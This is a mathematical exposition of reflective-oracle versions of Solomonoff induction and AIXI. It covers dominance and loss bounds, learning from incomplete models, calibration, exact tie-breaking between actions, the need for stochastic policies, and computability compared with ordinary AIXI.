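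The difference has a simple form. Neither ξ nor S loses probability as a string gets longer, so neither does ξ − S, which is never negative and starts at 1 − W. It follows that

ξ = S + (1 − W) · ρ

for some probability measure ρ. In other words, ξ is a Bayesian mixture with one additional hypothesis, which O determines and which carries all of the missing weight. Normalizing would amount to choosing ρ = S/W.

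The choice between the two constructions makes only a limited difference, because any two members of the reflective class that dominate the whole class also dominate each other. For example, ξ belongs to the class, so the mixture from rejection sampling gives it positive weight and therefore dominates it. This means the mixture also gives each hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight 2^(−K), even though the mixture's own prior is estimable.

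### Hypotheses built from the forecasts

Because ξ is in the class, other hypotheses in the class can use its forecasts. Kusum shows that any hypothesis that a program can compute from these forecasts is also in the class. One example is the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow the probabilities ξ gives them. This property is not guaranteed for Solomonoff's original class, because the original predictions are not even lower semicomputable.

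Suppose a table lists, for every history and every margin of error, a fraction within that margin of ξ's forecast. Many tables fit this description. A hypothesis is computable from ξ's forecasts if a single program can estimate the hypothesis's forecasts to any precision from any such table, and arrives at the same hypothesis whichever table it uses.

This last requirement excludes a program that would otherwise be a counterexample. The program looks up ξ's forecast to within 0.1 and outputs 0 if the entry is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. With any one table, it produces a single sequence, and ξ gives each bit of that sequence a probability of at most 0.6, so the sequence is outside the class. But when the forecast is exactly 1/2, one table may list 0.51 and another 0.49, so the program does not produce the same sequence with every table.

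To prove the closure result, Kusum has an oracle machine run the program and answer its requests for table entries by binary search. If a threshold equals the forecast, O may answer at random, so repeating the search could give a different entry. The machine therefore stores each entry and reuses it, so that all its answers come from one table. It can then estimate the hypothesis's forecasts and sample from them. The machine always halts, so completion leaves it unchanged.

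Suppose ξ uses the weights 2^(−K), and a program of n bits computes a hypothesis from ξ's forecasts. Then ξ gives every string at least 2^(−n−C) times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, where the constant C is the same for all such hypotheses.

### Recovering the class from the forecasts

Kusum also asks the converse, whether a program can compute every hypothesis in the class from the predictor's forecasts. Dominance alone does not ensure this. For any predictor that gives every string a positive probability, there is another measure that always stays within a factor of 2 of it but that no program can compute from the predictor's forecasts.

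The proof uses the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, each a run of 1s followed by a 0. It takes an infinite sequence of bits u that no program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. It then makes a copy of the predictor with a different forecast after the nth of these histories, doubling the odds of a 1 if the nth bit of u is 1 and halving them if it is 0. Any infinite sequence passes through at most one of these histories, the one that ends with its first 0. So at most one forecast along the sequence changes, and the probability of a string changes by at most a factor of 2. But no program can compute the copy's forecasts from the original ones, because comparing the two would reveal u.

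This does not settle the question for the reflective class, because the new measure may lie outside it. Kusum leaves open whether ξ's forecasts are enough to compute the whole class, and whether the class has any dominant member whose forecasts are not enough.

However, one can construct a dominant predictor whose forecasts are enough. Kusum's predictor, written ξ′ here, uses the same histories to store information about the other hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of one forecast for every history, so a program can number all machine-history pairs and assign each pair to a storage history. One such numbering begins as follows.

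| Storage history | Forecast stored there |
|---|---|
| 0 | T₁'s, for the empty history |
| 10 | T₁'s, after 0 |
| 110 | T₂'s, for the empty history |
| 1110 | T₁'s, after 1 |

If the completed machine assigns probability p to a 1, ξ′ assigns probability 1/3 + p/3 to a 1 at the corresponding storage history. For example, if p is 0.625, ξ′ assigns a probability of about 0.542. Everywhere else, ξ′ makes the same forecasts as ξ. To recover p, a program multiplies the stored forecast by 3 and subtracts 1. Since the list covers every machine, a program can compute every hypothesis in the class this way, including ξ′ itself.

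ξ′ is in the class because an oracle machine can estimate all of its forecasts. It is also still dominant. Along any sequence, it differs from ξ only in its forecast for the bit after the first 0, and there it gives each bit a probability of at least 1/3. So ξ′ gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ gives it. By the closure result, nothing outside the class is computable from the forecasts of ξ′, so the reflective class consists of exactly the hypotheses that are.

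An actual sequence passes through at most one storage history, so recovering the class requires the forecasts that ξ′ would make after histories that never occur. Given all of these forecasts, the shortest description of a hypothesis in terms of them is as long as its shortest description as an oracle machine, up to a constant. Kusum proves that if programs can compute exactly the reflective class from the forecasts of each of two dominant predictors, description lengths based on the two predictors differ by at most a constant. The details of the storage scheme therefore affect these lengths by at most a constant.

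## What the reflective predictor is guaranteed to learn

The guarantees for the reflective mixture ξ follow from dominance. Kusum gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of ν's shortest description.

### The limit on total loss

As with any mixture, dominance limits how far the total log loss of ξ on a string x can exceed that of ν. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The excess is then

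ln(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K · ln 2.

For K = 20, the limit is 13.9 nats over all time.

Now suppose that ν is the true source. If the source gives a 1 probability q and ξ gives it probability p, the expected extra loss of ξ at that step is

D = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. Its expected sum over all steps is at most K ln 2. For example, suppose the source is a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7. Each forecast of 0.5 by ξ adds 0.082 nats to the sum, so with K = 20 the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 168.

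Pinsker's inequality, D ≥ 2(p − q)², converts this into a limit on the forecast errors. The expected sum of squared errors is at most (K ln 2)/2, which is 6.9 for K = 20. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such errors is below 694. The expected number is finite for any positive threshold, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The bound does not determine when the errors occur. For example, if a source outputs 1 for a million steps and then switches to 0, ξ may make its worst forecast at the switch.

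If the source is deterministic, the limit implies that always guessing the bit with the higher probability under ξ leads to at most K wrong guesses. Each wrong guess adds at least ln 2 to the log loss, because ξ gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2.

Solomonoff's theorem for the ordinary predictor has the same form. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state it as a limit of k ln √2 plus a constant on the expected sum of squared errors, where k is the length of a program that computes the source. Since ln √2 is half of ln 2, the two limits grow at the same rate. Solomonoff's theorem requires a computable source, but the reflective version covers every source that an oracle machine can sample, including worlds that run the predictor. This wider coverage raises the limit only slightly for computable sources, because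 an oracle machine can ignore its oracle, so describing a computable source as an oracle machine takes at most a constant number of extra bits.

Wyeth and colleagues note that dominance implies strong merging, which means that the predictor's probabilities for all future events, not just the next bit, converge uniformly to the true ones. These include events about the whole infinite future, such as "no further 0 will ever appear".

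### The contrary world

The reflective class includes the contrary world, in which a machine queries O at each step about whether ξ gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and outputs the opposite of the answer.

For example, suppose the predictor mixes only two hypotheses. One is the contrary world, which has weight 0.1 and is the true source. The other, with weight 0.9, is a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.8.

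| Step | Weight of the contrary world | Its probability of a 1 | Forecast of a 1 | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.514 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.735 | 0.392 | 0.5 | 0, by chance |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.464 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

In the first two steps, the coin hypothesis has enough weight to keep the forecast above 1/2, so the contrary world outputs 0 with certainty and its weight increases. By the third step, the contrary world can't consistently output either bit with certainty. If it were certain to output 0, the forecast would be 0.21 and the world would have to output 1, while a certain 1 would make the forecast 0.95 and require the world to output 0. O therefore has to answer at random, with the probabilities that put the forecast at 1/2.

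Over the first two steps, the predictor's log loss is 2.0 nats higher than that of a forecaster who knew the source. The limit on this total excess is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. Some chance runs of 1s would push the forecast away from 1/2 again, but the limit restricts how often this can happen.

The same reasoning works for the full class. Let the contrary world have weight 2^(−K). Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, the next bit is certain and ξ assigns it a probability below 1/2, so that step adds more than ln 2 to the extra loss. The expected extra loss at the other steps is never negative, and the expected total is at most K ln 2. The expected number of steps with a forecast other than 1/2 is therefore below K.

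The world's own probability of a 1 need not be exactly 1/2 at those steps, as the table shows, but it converges to 1/2 by the general theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues give this as the solution and describe the predictor as converging to perfect predictions. Its probabilities become correct, but in the long run it guesses individual bits no better than chance. The contrary world can't keep outputting the bit that ξ rates less likely once ξ assigns both bits equal probability.

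### Models that leave some probabilities open

The theorem above requires the true source to be in the reflective class. A forecaster may know something reliable about a source without a complete hypothesis, for example that the probability of rain is always between 0.6 and 0.8 after a day like today. Kusum proves that ξ also learns regularities of this kind, using a special case of the incomplete models that Kosoy formalized in 2017 as convex sets of probability measures.

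An incomplete model here consists of two computable functions, l and u, which give lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1 after each history. Where the model makes no prediction, l is 0 and u is 1. A source is compatible with the model if its probabilities always stay within these limits. The source may be uncomputable and may lie outside the reflective class.

Since no hypothesis in the class has to match such a source, Kusum compares ξ with a hypothesis that copies any forecast of ξ between l and u and replaces any other with the nearer limit. With limits of 0.6 and 0.8, it changes a forecast of 0.5 to 0.6, leaves 0.7 unchanged and changes 0.9 to 0.8. A program can compute this hypothesis from the forecasts of ξ, so the closure result puts it in the reflective class, and ξ dominates it. The total loss of ξ therefore exceeds that of the comparison hypothesis by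 at most (K + C) ln 2 on every sequence, where K is now the length of the shortest program for the two limits and C is a constant that does not depend on the model. The losses cancel at steps where the two forecasts agree.

When the forecasts differ, the comparison hypothesis does better on average under every compatible source. Suppose ξ forecasts 0.5 and the limits are 0.6 and 0.8. Moving the forecast to 0.6 reduces the average log loss by 0.020 nats if the true probability is 0.6, and by 0.061 nats if it is 0.7. The reduction is smallest when the true probability equals the nearer limit. Even then, by Pinsker's inequality, it is at least twice the square of the change in the forecast.

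Write dₜ for the distance between the forecast of ξ at step t and the permitted interval, with dₜ = 0 inside it. Kusum's theorem states that, for every compatible source,

expected value of Σₜ dₜ² ≤ (K + C) · (ln 2)/2.

So dₜ converges to 0 with probability 1. If K + C is 20, the expected number of steps at which ξ is more than 0.1 outside the interval is again below 694. The theorem applies to every computable incomplete model at once, so ξ doesn't need to be given a particular model to use.

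Kusum extends the theorem to events that concern the next m bits, such as "at least one of the next seven bits is 1". The limit for these events is m(K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C)(ln 2)/2, where K now also covers the description of m and the events. The extra factor of m arises because forecasts made at successive steps concern overlapping blocks of bits, and the proof requires blocks that do not overlap. The steps are therefore split into m groups. With seven-bit events, one group contains steps 1, 8, 15 and so on. Each group has its own comparison hypothesis, and specifying the group takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ bits.

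The AI Alignment Forum post *two questions about solomonoff induction* asks whether the ordinary predictor learns the bias of a coin that lands 1 with an uncomputable probability r. Kusum's theorem implies that the reflective predictor does. Any two fractions on either side of r can serve as constant limits. The coin is compatible with them, so the forecasts of ξ approach the interval between them with probability 1. The fractions can be arbitrarily close together, so the forecasts converge to r. But a narrower interval generally takes longer to describe, so this argument gives no finite bound on the total loss relative to the true coin.

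### Rules for some of the bits

An incomplete model can also be a rule that determines some bits and leaves the rest open. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. It notes that a child would quickly learn to predict the even bits. Classification has the same structure when a learner sees an image of a character, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable source generates the images.

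For the repeated bits, the comparison hypothesis copies ξ on the odd bits and predicts a repeat with certainty on the even bits. On every sequence that obeys the rule, it has the same loss as ξ on the odd bits and no loss on the even bits, so the total loss of ξ on the even bits is at most (K + C) ln 2, where K is the length of the rule's description. Guessing the more likely bit under ξ therefore leads to at most K + C mistakes on the even bits of every such sequence, even if an adversary chooses the odd bits after seeing the forecasts.

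This argument does not work for the ordinary predictor M, because nothing ensures that M's class contains the comparison hypothesis.

Lattimore and colleagues showed that M can fail on this rule. They constructed strings after which M assigns high probability to the sequence ending. The construction starts with a number n and an empty string z. It approximates M from below, and whenever the lower bound on M(z0) or M(z1) passes 2⁻ⁿ, it extends z with the other bit. Each extension excludes a branch with more than 2⁻ⁿ of M's probability, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ extensions. When z stops growing, M(z0) and M(z1) are each at most 2⁻ⁿ. But a program that contains n can print z, so M(z) is at least some constant times 1/n². For large n, almost all of M(z) therefore comes from programs that print z and then nothing more.

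They join strings of this kind into an infinite sequence and write each bit twice. At infinitely many even positions, M then loses at least a fixed fraction of its probability, so the probability it gives the correct bit does not converge to 1, though it never falls below some fixed positive number.

Rescaling M's forecasts to sum to 1 solves this problem. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if a sequence obeys a computable rule that determines some of its bits, the probability the normalized predictor assigns to those bits converges to 1. They were surprised that normalization mattered, because earlier convergence results did not depend on it. Their proof relied on an unpublished result that its discoverers had shared privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, so they used another method to prove convergence for a slightly smaller set of rules.

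Lattimore and colleagues also asked whether the normalized predictor's total error on such bits has a limit proportional to the length of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that the total can be infinite, even for repeated bits. For some sequences, the total error over the first N bits is at least proportional to log N / log log N for infinitely many N. This growth is very slow, and the total becomes finite if each error is first raised to any fixed power above 1. But their limit on that total grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule, and they do not know whether a polynomial limit is possible. The reflective predictor's total error is finite without raising the errors to a power, and its limit grows only linearly with the program's length, because an error of 1 − p adds at least 1 − p nats to the log loss.

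Their proof describes the difficulty as a game. Alice gradually raises her probabilities for strings, as a computer does when it approximates M from below. Bob has to build a competing semimeasure that keeps Alice's errors small relative to his own probabilities. If Alice could compute her final probabilities in advance, Bob could copy her odds on the free bits and follow the rule on the others, and the total error would be at most 1. Bob's strategy uses the same idea as Kusum's comparison hypothesis. It fails in the ordinary setting because Alice can raise her probabilities after Bob has committed to his. With a reflective oracle, a machine can estimate the forecasts of ξ to any chosen precision, so later revisions can't defeat the strategy.

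Infinite total error affects long-term forecasts. After a long run of 0s, M assigns probability near 1 to the 0s continuing forever. This can fail if only the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits can be anything. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that, for some choices of the odd bits, the product of the probabilities M gives to 0 at all later even positions is 0, no matter where the product starts. M's forecasts then in effect predict that a 1 will eventually appear at an even position, even though the probability of a 1 at the next even position approaches 0. These choices of the odd bits are uncomputable, and every computable source gives the set of them probability 0. For ξ, the corresponding product always approaches 1 as the starting position moves later, because ξ's total loss on the even bits is finite.

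An ordinary predictor's total error also has a finite limit if someone specifies in advance which bits it has to predict and it treats the others as inputs, as AIXI treats its own actions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the total error is then at most k ln 2 plus a constant for a rule of k bits. The reflective predictor achieves a similar limit without anyone specifying the bits, and it does so for overlapping rules at the same time.

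Lattimore and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to rules that give probabilities. Kusum answers this question for ξ but not for the ordinary predictor. If a computable rule gives the true probability at infinitely many steps, then with probability 1 the forecasts of ξ at those steps converge to the rule's probabilities. This result also answers the reflective version of the forum post's second question, in which a fair coin determines the odd bits and an uncomputable adversary, who can see past bits but not future ones, chooses the even bits. The forecasts of ξ on the odd bits converge to 1/2.

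### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the bits to which it assigns a 0.7 probability of being 1 should turn out to be 1. Dawid showed that a Bayesian predictor assigns probability 0 to the set of sequences on which it is miscalibrated. Kusum proves a version of this result for ξ that holds on every sequence, with no assumption about the source.

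The proof shows that if ξ stayed miscalibrated, another hypothesis would eventually outpredict it by more than is possible. Suppose ξ keeps giving a 0.7 probability that the next bit is 1, but only half of those bits are 1. A hypothesis that copies ξ but changes each 0.7 to 0.595 gains an average of 0.069 nats on each of those bits, so after 1,000 of them it is 69 nats ahead. Since this hypothesis is in the reflective class, its lead over ξ has a fixed limit, so ξ cannot keep making this error forever.

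In general, the comparison hypothesis multiplies the probability that ξ gives to each outcome x, which is 0 or 1, by

1 + y · w(p) · (x − p).

Here p is the forecast of a 1, and y is a fraction between −1/2 and 1/2 that sets the direction and size of the change. The weight w(p) is between 0 and 1 and selects the forecasts to test. Let W be the total weight so far, and let A be an upper bound on the leads of the two hypotheses that use y and −y. For positive y, the weighted average of x − p is within A/(yW) + y of 0. As W grows without limit, the first term goes to 0, and y can be chosen as small as one likes, so the average converges to 0.

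A test of forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, can use a w that rises gradually from 0 at 0.6 to 1, stays there for a while and falls gradually back to 0 at 0.8. If W grows without limit, the distance between the weighted frequency of 1s and the range from 0.6 to 0.8 tends to 0.

The weights must be computable from approximations of the forecast, so they cannot jump from 0 to 1 at an exact value. For example, a world outside the class could compare each forecast with 1/2 exactly and always output the less likely bit, or 1 if there is a tie. Whenever ξ gave 1 a probability above 1/2, the bit would be 0, so a test with a sharp cutoff at 1/2 could show that ξ is miscalibrated. But if infinitely many forecasts were above 0.51, we could use a weight that rises from 0 at 0.505 to 1 at 0.51. The total weight would grow without limit, and the weighted average forecast would exceed the weighted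 average outcome by at least 0.505, which Kusum's result rules out. The same reasoning applies to forecasts below 0.49 and to any other margin, so the forecasts of ξ converge to 1/2 even in this world, which no hypothesis in the class describes.

### Where the guarantees stop

A calibrated predictor can still have unlimited loss on a source outside the class. In the example just given, ξ loses at least ln 2 on every bit, while a forecaster who knew how the world worked would lose nothing. An incomplete model may capture some regularity in such a source, but Kusum's theorem gives no further guarantee if no computable bounds constrain the source's probabilities.

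Even for sources in the class, convergence is guaranteed only on histories that actually occur. Two predictors can agree on those histories and still make very different forecasts after histories that never occur. This matters more for an agent than for a predictor, because an agent's actions affect which histories occur.

The limit on the extra loss also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, as Kusum notes, but that constant can be large. If a source takes 20 bits to describe in one language and 2,000 in another, the limit rises from 13.9 to 1,386 nats, although the forecasts converge in both cases. The limit is therefore informative only if the language is fixed in advance and the source has a short description in it.

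Different priors matter less if the predictors share an oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that a single reflective oracle can support universal predictors with different priors. These predictors all dominate the same class, so their forecasts converge to the same probabilities whenever the source is in that class.

Predictors that use different oracles have no such guarantee. Both learn every computable source, since both classes contain it, but their predictions may differ forever on other sources. Suppose one predictor uses a limit-computable oracle O, and the other uses a reflective oracle O′ that completes the output of a silently looping machine as follows. After a history of n bits, the machine's completed probability of a 1 is 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and 0 if it does not. Such an O′ exists because every possible completion of this machine occurs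 in some reflective oracle. A machine that uses O′ can then solve the halting problem, so it can generate the limit-computable sequence described earlier that lies outside the first predictor's class. On this sequence, the second predictor eventually gives each actual bit a probability near 1, while the first never gives it a probability above 0.6.

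## How reflective AIXI chooses its actions

Reflective AIXI takes the action with the highest value in a reflective mixture of environments. A world can contain this agent only if an oracle machine can both predict percepts and choose an action. The machine predicts percepts much as it predicts sequences. To choose an action, it must use the oracle once more, because two actions may have exactly the same value.

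### Actions as inputs

Every symbol in a sequence of bits has to be predicted, but an agent's history also contains actions, which the agent chooses. Leike and colleagues therefore treat actions only as inputs. An oracle machine T reads the history and the current action and outputs the next percept, coded as a string of bits. The oracle O completes the machine's output bit by bit, or one whole percept at a time if O is a typed oracle. For a fixed O, the reflective environment class contains the completed environment of every oracle machine.

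Write ν(e | a) for the probability that environment ν gives to a sequence of percepts e when the agent takes the sequence of actions a. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual percepts, with no factor for the actions. The same constructions as for sequences give a mixture ξ that belongs to the class and dominates every environment in it, whatever the agent does:

ξ(e | a) ≥ w(ν) · ν(e | a) for all e and a.

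After the history made up of a and e, the weight of ν changes from w(ν) to w(ν) · ν(e | a) / ξ(e | a).

For example, suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at each of two steps, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The right lever gives 1 with probability 0.4. The left lever gives 1 with probability 0.9 in a high-reward environment, which has weight 0.25, and with probability 0.1 in a low-reward one, which has weight 0.75.

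| First pull and reward | Weight of the generous environment | Value of left at step 2 | Value of right at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, 1 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Left, 0 | 0.036 | 0.129 | 0.4 |
| Right, 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Pulling the right lever leaves the weights unchanged because both environments assign the same probabilities to that lever's rewards. The agent's actions affect what evidence it gets, but they are not themselves evidence.

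The agent works backwards to find the values at step 1. The left lever gives a reward with probability 0.3 at step 1. If it does, the best action at step 2 is worth 0.7; otherwise, it is worth 0.4. If both steps count equally, the value of starting with left is (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4)/2 = 0.395. Starting with right is worth (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, so the agent should pull the right lever.

### Computing the value to any precision

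When the future is infinite, the tree of actions and percepts has no last step. Leike and colleagues showed that a machine with access to O can still compute the optimal value to any precision, for any environment in the class. The machine cuts the tree off at some step m, estimates the probability of each percept by binary search, and then works backwards as in the lever example.

The result is a lower bound on the value, because the machine leaves out only the rewards after step m, and rewards are never negative. Those rewards can add at most Γₘ₊₁/Γₜ, the share of the discount weight that falls after step m, where t is the current step. This share tends to 0 as m grows, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the value also tends to 0.

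Suppose γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, there are two actions and four possible percepts, and the machine looks ten steps ahead. Rewards after the tenth step can add at most 2⁻¹⁰ to the value, which is less than 0.001. If the machine estimates each percept's probability to within 0.001, the errors add at most 0.008, because errors at later steps count for less. The machine therefore computes the value to within 0.01. The tree has 8¹⁰ branches, or more than a billion, but computing time does not matter here.

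This method requires the machine to estimate Γₜ, the total discount weight from step t onward. Wyeth and colleagues point out that being able to estimate each γₜ is not enough, because adding these up gives only lower bounds on Γₜ. But a machine that can estimate every Γₜ can also estimate each γₜ, which is Γₜ − Γₜ₊₁.

A machine can approximate the maxima in the tree. If it can compute the values of two actions to within 0.01, it can also compute the larger value to within 0.01, even if it can't determine which action has that value.

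### Why this does not select an action

The agent can easily choose between two actions with values 0.7 and 0.4. If its estimates are accurate to within 0.1, the first will be between 0.6 and 0.8 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, which is enough to show that the first action is better.

If both values are exactly 0.5, either action would do, but the ranges overlap however accurate the estimates become. A machine that waits for them to separate never acts. It also can't conclude that the values are equal, because the next estimate might reveal a difference of one in a trillion.

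One solution is to stop at a fixed precision. If the machine estimates each value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the higher estimate, the action it picks is worth at most ε less than the best one. Leike and Hutter use a method of this kind to avoid ties in AIXI. Reflective AIXI avoids this loss because the oracle can compare the values exactly.

### The tie-breaking query

Call the two actions α and β, and let V(α) and V(β) be their optimal values after the current history. Leike and colleagues construct a machine T that outputs 1 with probability

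(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2.

The values differ by at most 1, so this formula always gives a probability, which is 1/2 exactly when the values are equal. The agent asks O whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It takes α if the answer is 1 and β if the answer is 0.

| V(α) | V(β) | Probability that T outputs 1 | Oracle's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1 | α |
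| 0.395 | 0.4 | 0.4975 | 0 | β |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 or 0, possibly at random | α or β |

T has only estimates of the two values, but it can still output 1 with probability exactly 0.65 by using the same interval routine as the universal predictor. T's two output probabilities sum to 1, so O has no missing probability to assign, and O's answers about T depend only on the true values.

The agent never runs T. It queries the oracle about T instead, so it always takes the action it prefers, even when the preference is small. If it ran T and took α whenever the output was 1, it would take the worse action 35% of the time in the first row of the table, and its expected value would be 0.595 instead of 0.7.

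An answer of 1 means that α is at least as good as β, and an answer of 0 means that β is at least as good as α. The agent can't tell from the answer whether the two are tied, but either answer is enough for it to choose well, and neither requires confirming that two numbers are equal.

Leike and colleagues assume only two actions. For larger sets, Wyeth and colleagues build a machine like T for each pair of actions and have the agent compare each new action with the best one so far. Suppose four actions have values 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The second beats the first, and either the second or the third may win the next comparison because their values are equal. The winner then beats the fourth, because the machine for that pair outputs 1 with probability 0.75. The agent needs one query fewer than the number of actions, and it always ends with an action of the highest value.

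### Why the policy has to be stochastic

The resulting policy may act at random when actions tie, because O may answer at random. Every environment also has a deterministic optimal policy, such as one that always takes α in a tie. But Leike and colleagues note that oracle machines typically can't run such policies.

An example adapted from Wyeth and colleagues shows why. Let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be a list of all oracle machines, each treated as a policy. At step t, the environment samples an action from the completion of Tₜ on the history so far. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the other action and 0 for taking the same one. This environment is in the reflective class, since an oracle machine can sample from any completion.

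Suppose some oracle machine runs a deterministic optimal policy for this environment. That machine is on the list, say as Tₖ. At step k, the environment's sample is certain to match the policy's action, so the policy gets reward 0, while the other action would give it reward 1. With γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, the policy's action has value at most 1/2, even if every later reward is 1. The other action has value at least 3/4, because at every later step one of the two actions gives reward 1 with probability at least 1/2. The policy is therefore not optimal.

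The policy that uses the tie-breaking query is on the list too. When its turn comes, it cannot be certain to take either action, for the same reason, so it must randomize. Since it never gives any probability to a worse action, the two actions must have exactly equal values. The oracle's answers make the values equal by affecting what the environment does, and a reflective oracle has answers that are consistent with their own effects.

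### Environments that contain the agent

Every environment in the reflective class has an optimal policy that an oracle machine can run. Fallenstein and colleagues stated this theorem in 2015 without a proof, and Leike and colleagues proved it in 2016. Since ξ is itself in the class, an oracle machine can run reflective AIXI, which is the policy that is optimal in ξ.

An environment in the class can therefore use reflective AIXI as a subroutine. For example, when one reflective AIXI plays matching pennies against another, a machine can produce the player's environment by querying O for the opponent's choice, comparing it with the player's action and outputting the reward. This machine is on the list, so the player's mixture gives the environment positive weight. AIXI's mixture could not do this for a game against another AIXI.

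The mixture treats environments that contain other agents the same as any others. MIRI describes other agents as a "non-distinguished part" of the environment, meaning that the formalism doesn't specify which part of a program is an agent.

Reflective AIXI estimates percept probabilities by querying O about machines rather than running them, which avoids the regress of players simulating each other. The players still depend on each other circularly, but the existence proof for reflective oracles guarantees that some oracle can answer all the queries consistently.

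### Comparison with AIXI

Reflective AIXI is limit computable if its oracle O is. When there are two actions, its probability of taking α is the probability that O answers 1 to the tie-breaking query, and a program with no oracle can approximate that probability in the limit. The table below compares this result with those of Leike and Hutter.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
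| Optimal agent in a known computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with the original definition of value | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| AIXI with the step-by-step definition of value | Not settled | Limit computable |
| Reflective AIXI with a limit-computable oracle | Limit computable | Limit computable |

The results in the second row hold for some universal machines, and those in the last column hold for some ε. Leike and Hutter proved only that the exactly optimal agent in the third row is at most one level harder than limit computable.

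The original definition of value causes problems when environments can end. Leike and Hutter give an example in which action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. The original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end, so α has value 0 and the agent takes β. Environments in the reflective class never end, because O supplies further percepts when a machine stops producing them, so the two definitions agree. With γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, α then has a value between 0.5 and 1, depending on what O supplies, and β has value 0.005, so the agent takes α whichever oracle it uses.

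Completion also changes what can be learned from the agent's choices. To show how hard AIXI's choices are to compute, Leike and Hutter use an environment in which action α leads to a reward of 1/2 at every later step. Action β leads to a reward of 1 at every later step if a certain program halts. If the program doesn't halt, the environment eventually ends after β. They give this environment so much weight in the mixture that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy whose value is within 1/9 of the best possible has to solve the halting problem.

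In the reflective version, β is still worth 1 if the program halts. If it never halts, O supplies the missing percepts, which may include high rewards. For some programs that never halt, a limit-computable O must make β worth at least 1/2. Otherwise one could tell from reflective AIXI's choices which programs halt. This is impossible for any limit-computable O, by Leike and colleagues' argument that reflective oracles are not halting oracles.

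Reflective AIXI is easier to compute partly because it faces a different problem. It acts optimally in the completed environment, where those rewards do arrive. The same choice could be bad in an environment that ended instead.

### What a computer can approximate

Leike and colleagues' proof that some reflective oracle is limit computable also shows how an ordinary computer would approximate the agent. The computer puts all possible queries in a list. At stage k, it has a provisional table with an answer probability for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It then proceeds as follows:

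1. Run each machine that these queries concern for at most k steps, using the table to answer the machine's own queries. Stop a run if it makes a query outside the table. This gives lower bounds on the machine's output probabilities.
2. Check the table against these bounds. If a machine already outputs 1 with probability above a query's threshold, for example, the table must have the answer 1 for that query.
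3. If the table passes, extend it to k + 1 queries, changing each earlier entry by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes the check, go back and try a different table.

Since a reflective oracle exists, rounding its answers gives a table that passes at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the computer returns to any given stage only finitely often. The tables converge to a reflective oracle.

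To guess reflective AIXI's action after some history, the computer looks up the entry for that history's tie-breaking query. If the value of α is 0.7 and the value of β is 0.4, the entry converges to 1, so the guess is always α from some stage on. Earlier guesses may be β, because the early runs of T are too short to show that T outputs 1 more than half the time.

This is what Leike and colleagues mean by an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any time and read off an answer, which will be right if the algorithm has run long enough, but nothing indicates how long that is. A guess that has stayed the same for a million stages may still change if the computer has to abandon the table behind it. The algorithm can't guarantee an action within a chosen ε of the best either, since it gives no bound on its current error.

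An agent that had to act would face this problem at every step. Each history has its own query, and the guesses for different histories settle at different stages. At any stage, the table covers only finitely many histories, so the whole policy is never finished. Leike and colleagues suggest that such approximations could lead to practical methods, but their algorithm has no limit on how long an agent would have to wait for a good action.

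## Which of AIXI's guarantees survive

Reflective AIXI takes the actions that are best according to its own mixture, but it may still do poorly in its actual environment because the mixture may be wrong about that environment. Several theorems about AIXI address this problem. Most of them carry over to reflective AIXI, but so do the results showing that some of these theorems guarantee little.

### Learning the value of its own policy

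Write V(π, ν | h) for the value of policy π in environment ν after history h. Suppose an agent follows π in an environment μ from its class. On-policy value convergence means that, with probability 1, the mixture's estimate of the value of π converges to the true value as the history grows:

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0.

Hutter proved this for AIXI's class, and Leike and colleagues state it for the reflective class. In both cases it follows from dominance. Multiplying both sides of the dominance inequality for percepts by π's action probabilities extends it to whole histories. As with sequences, the mixture's probabilities for all future events then converge uniformly to the true ones. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if no event's probability is off by more than 0.01, the estimated value is off by at most 0.01.

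The reflective version also covers matching pennies between two reflective AIXIs, so each player's estimate of its own future winnings becomes correct.

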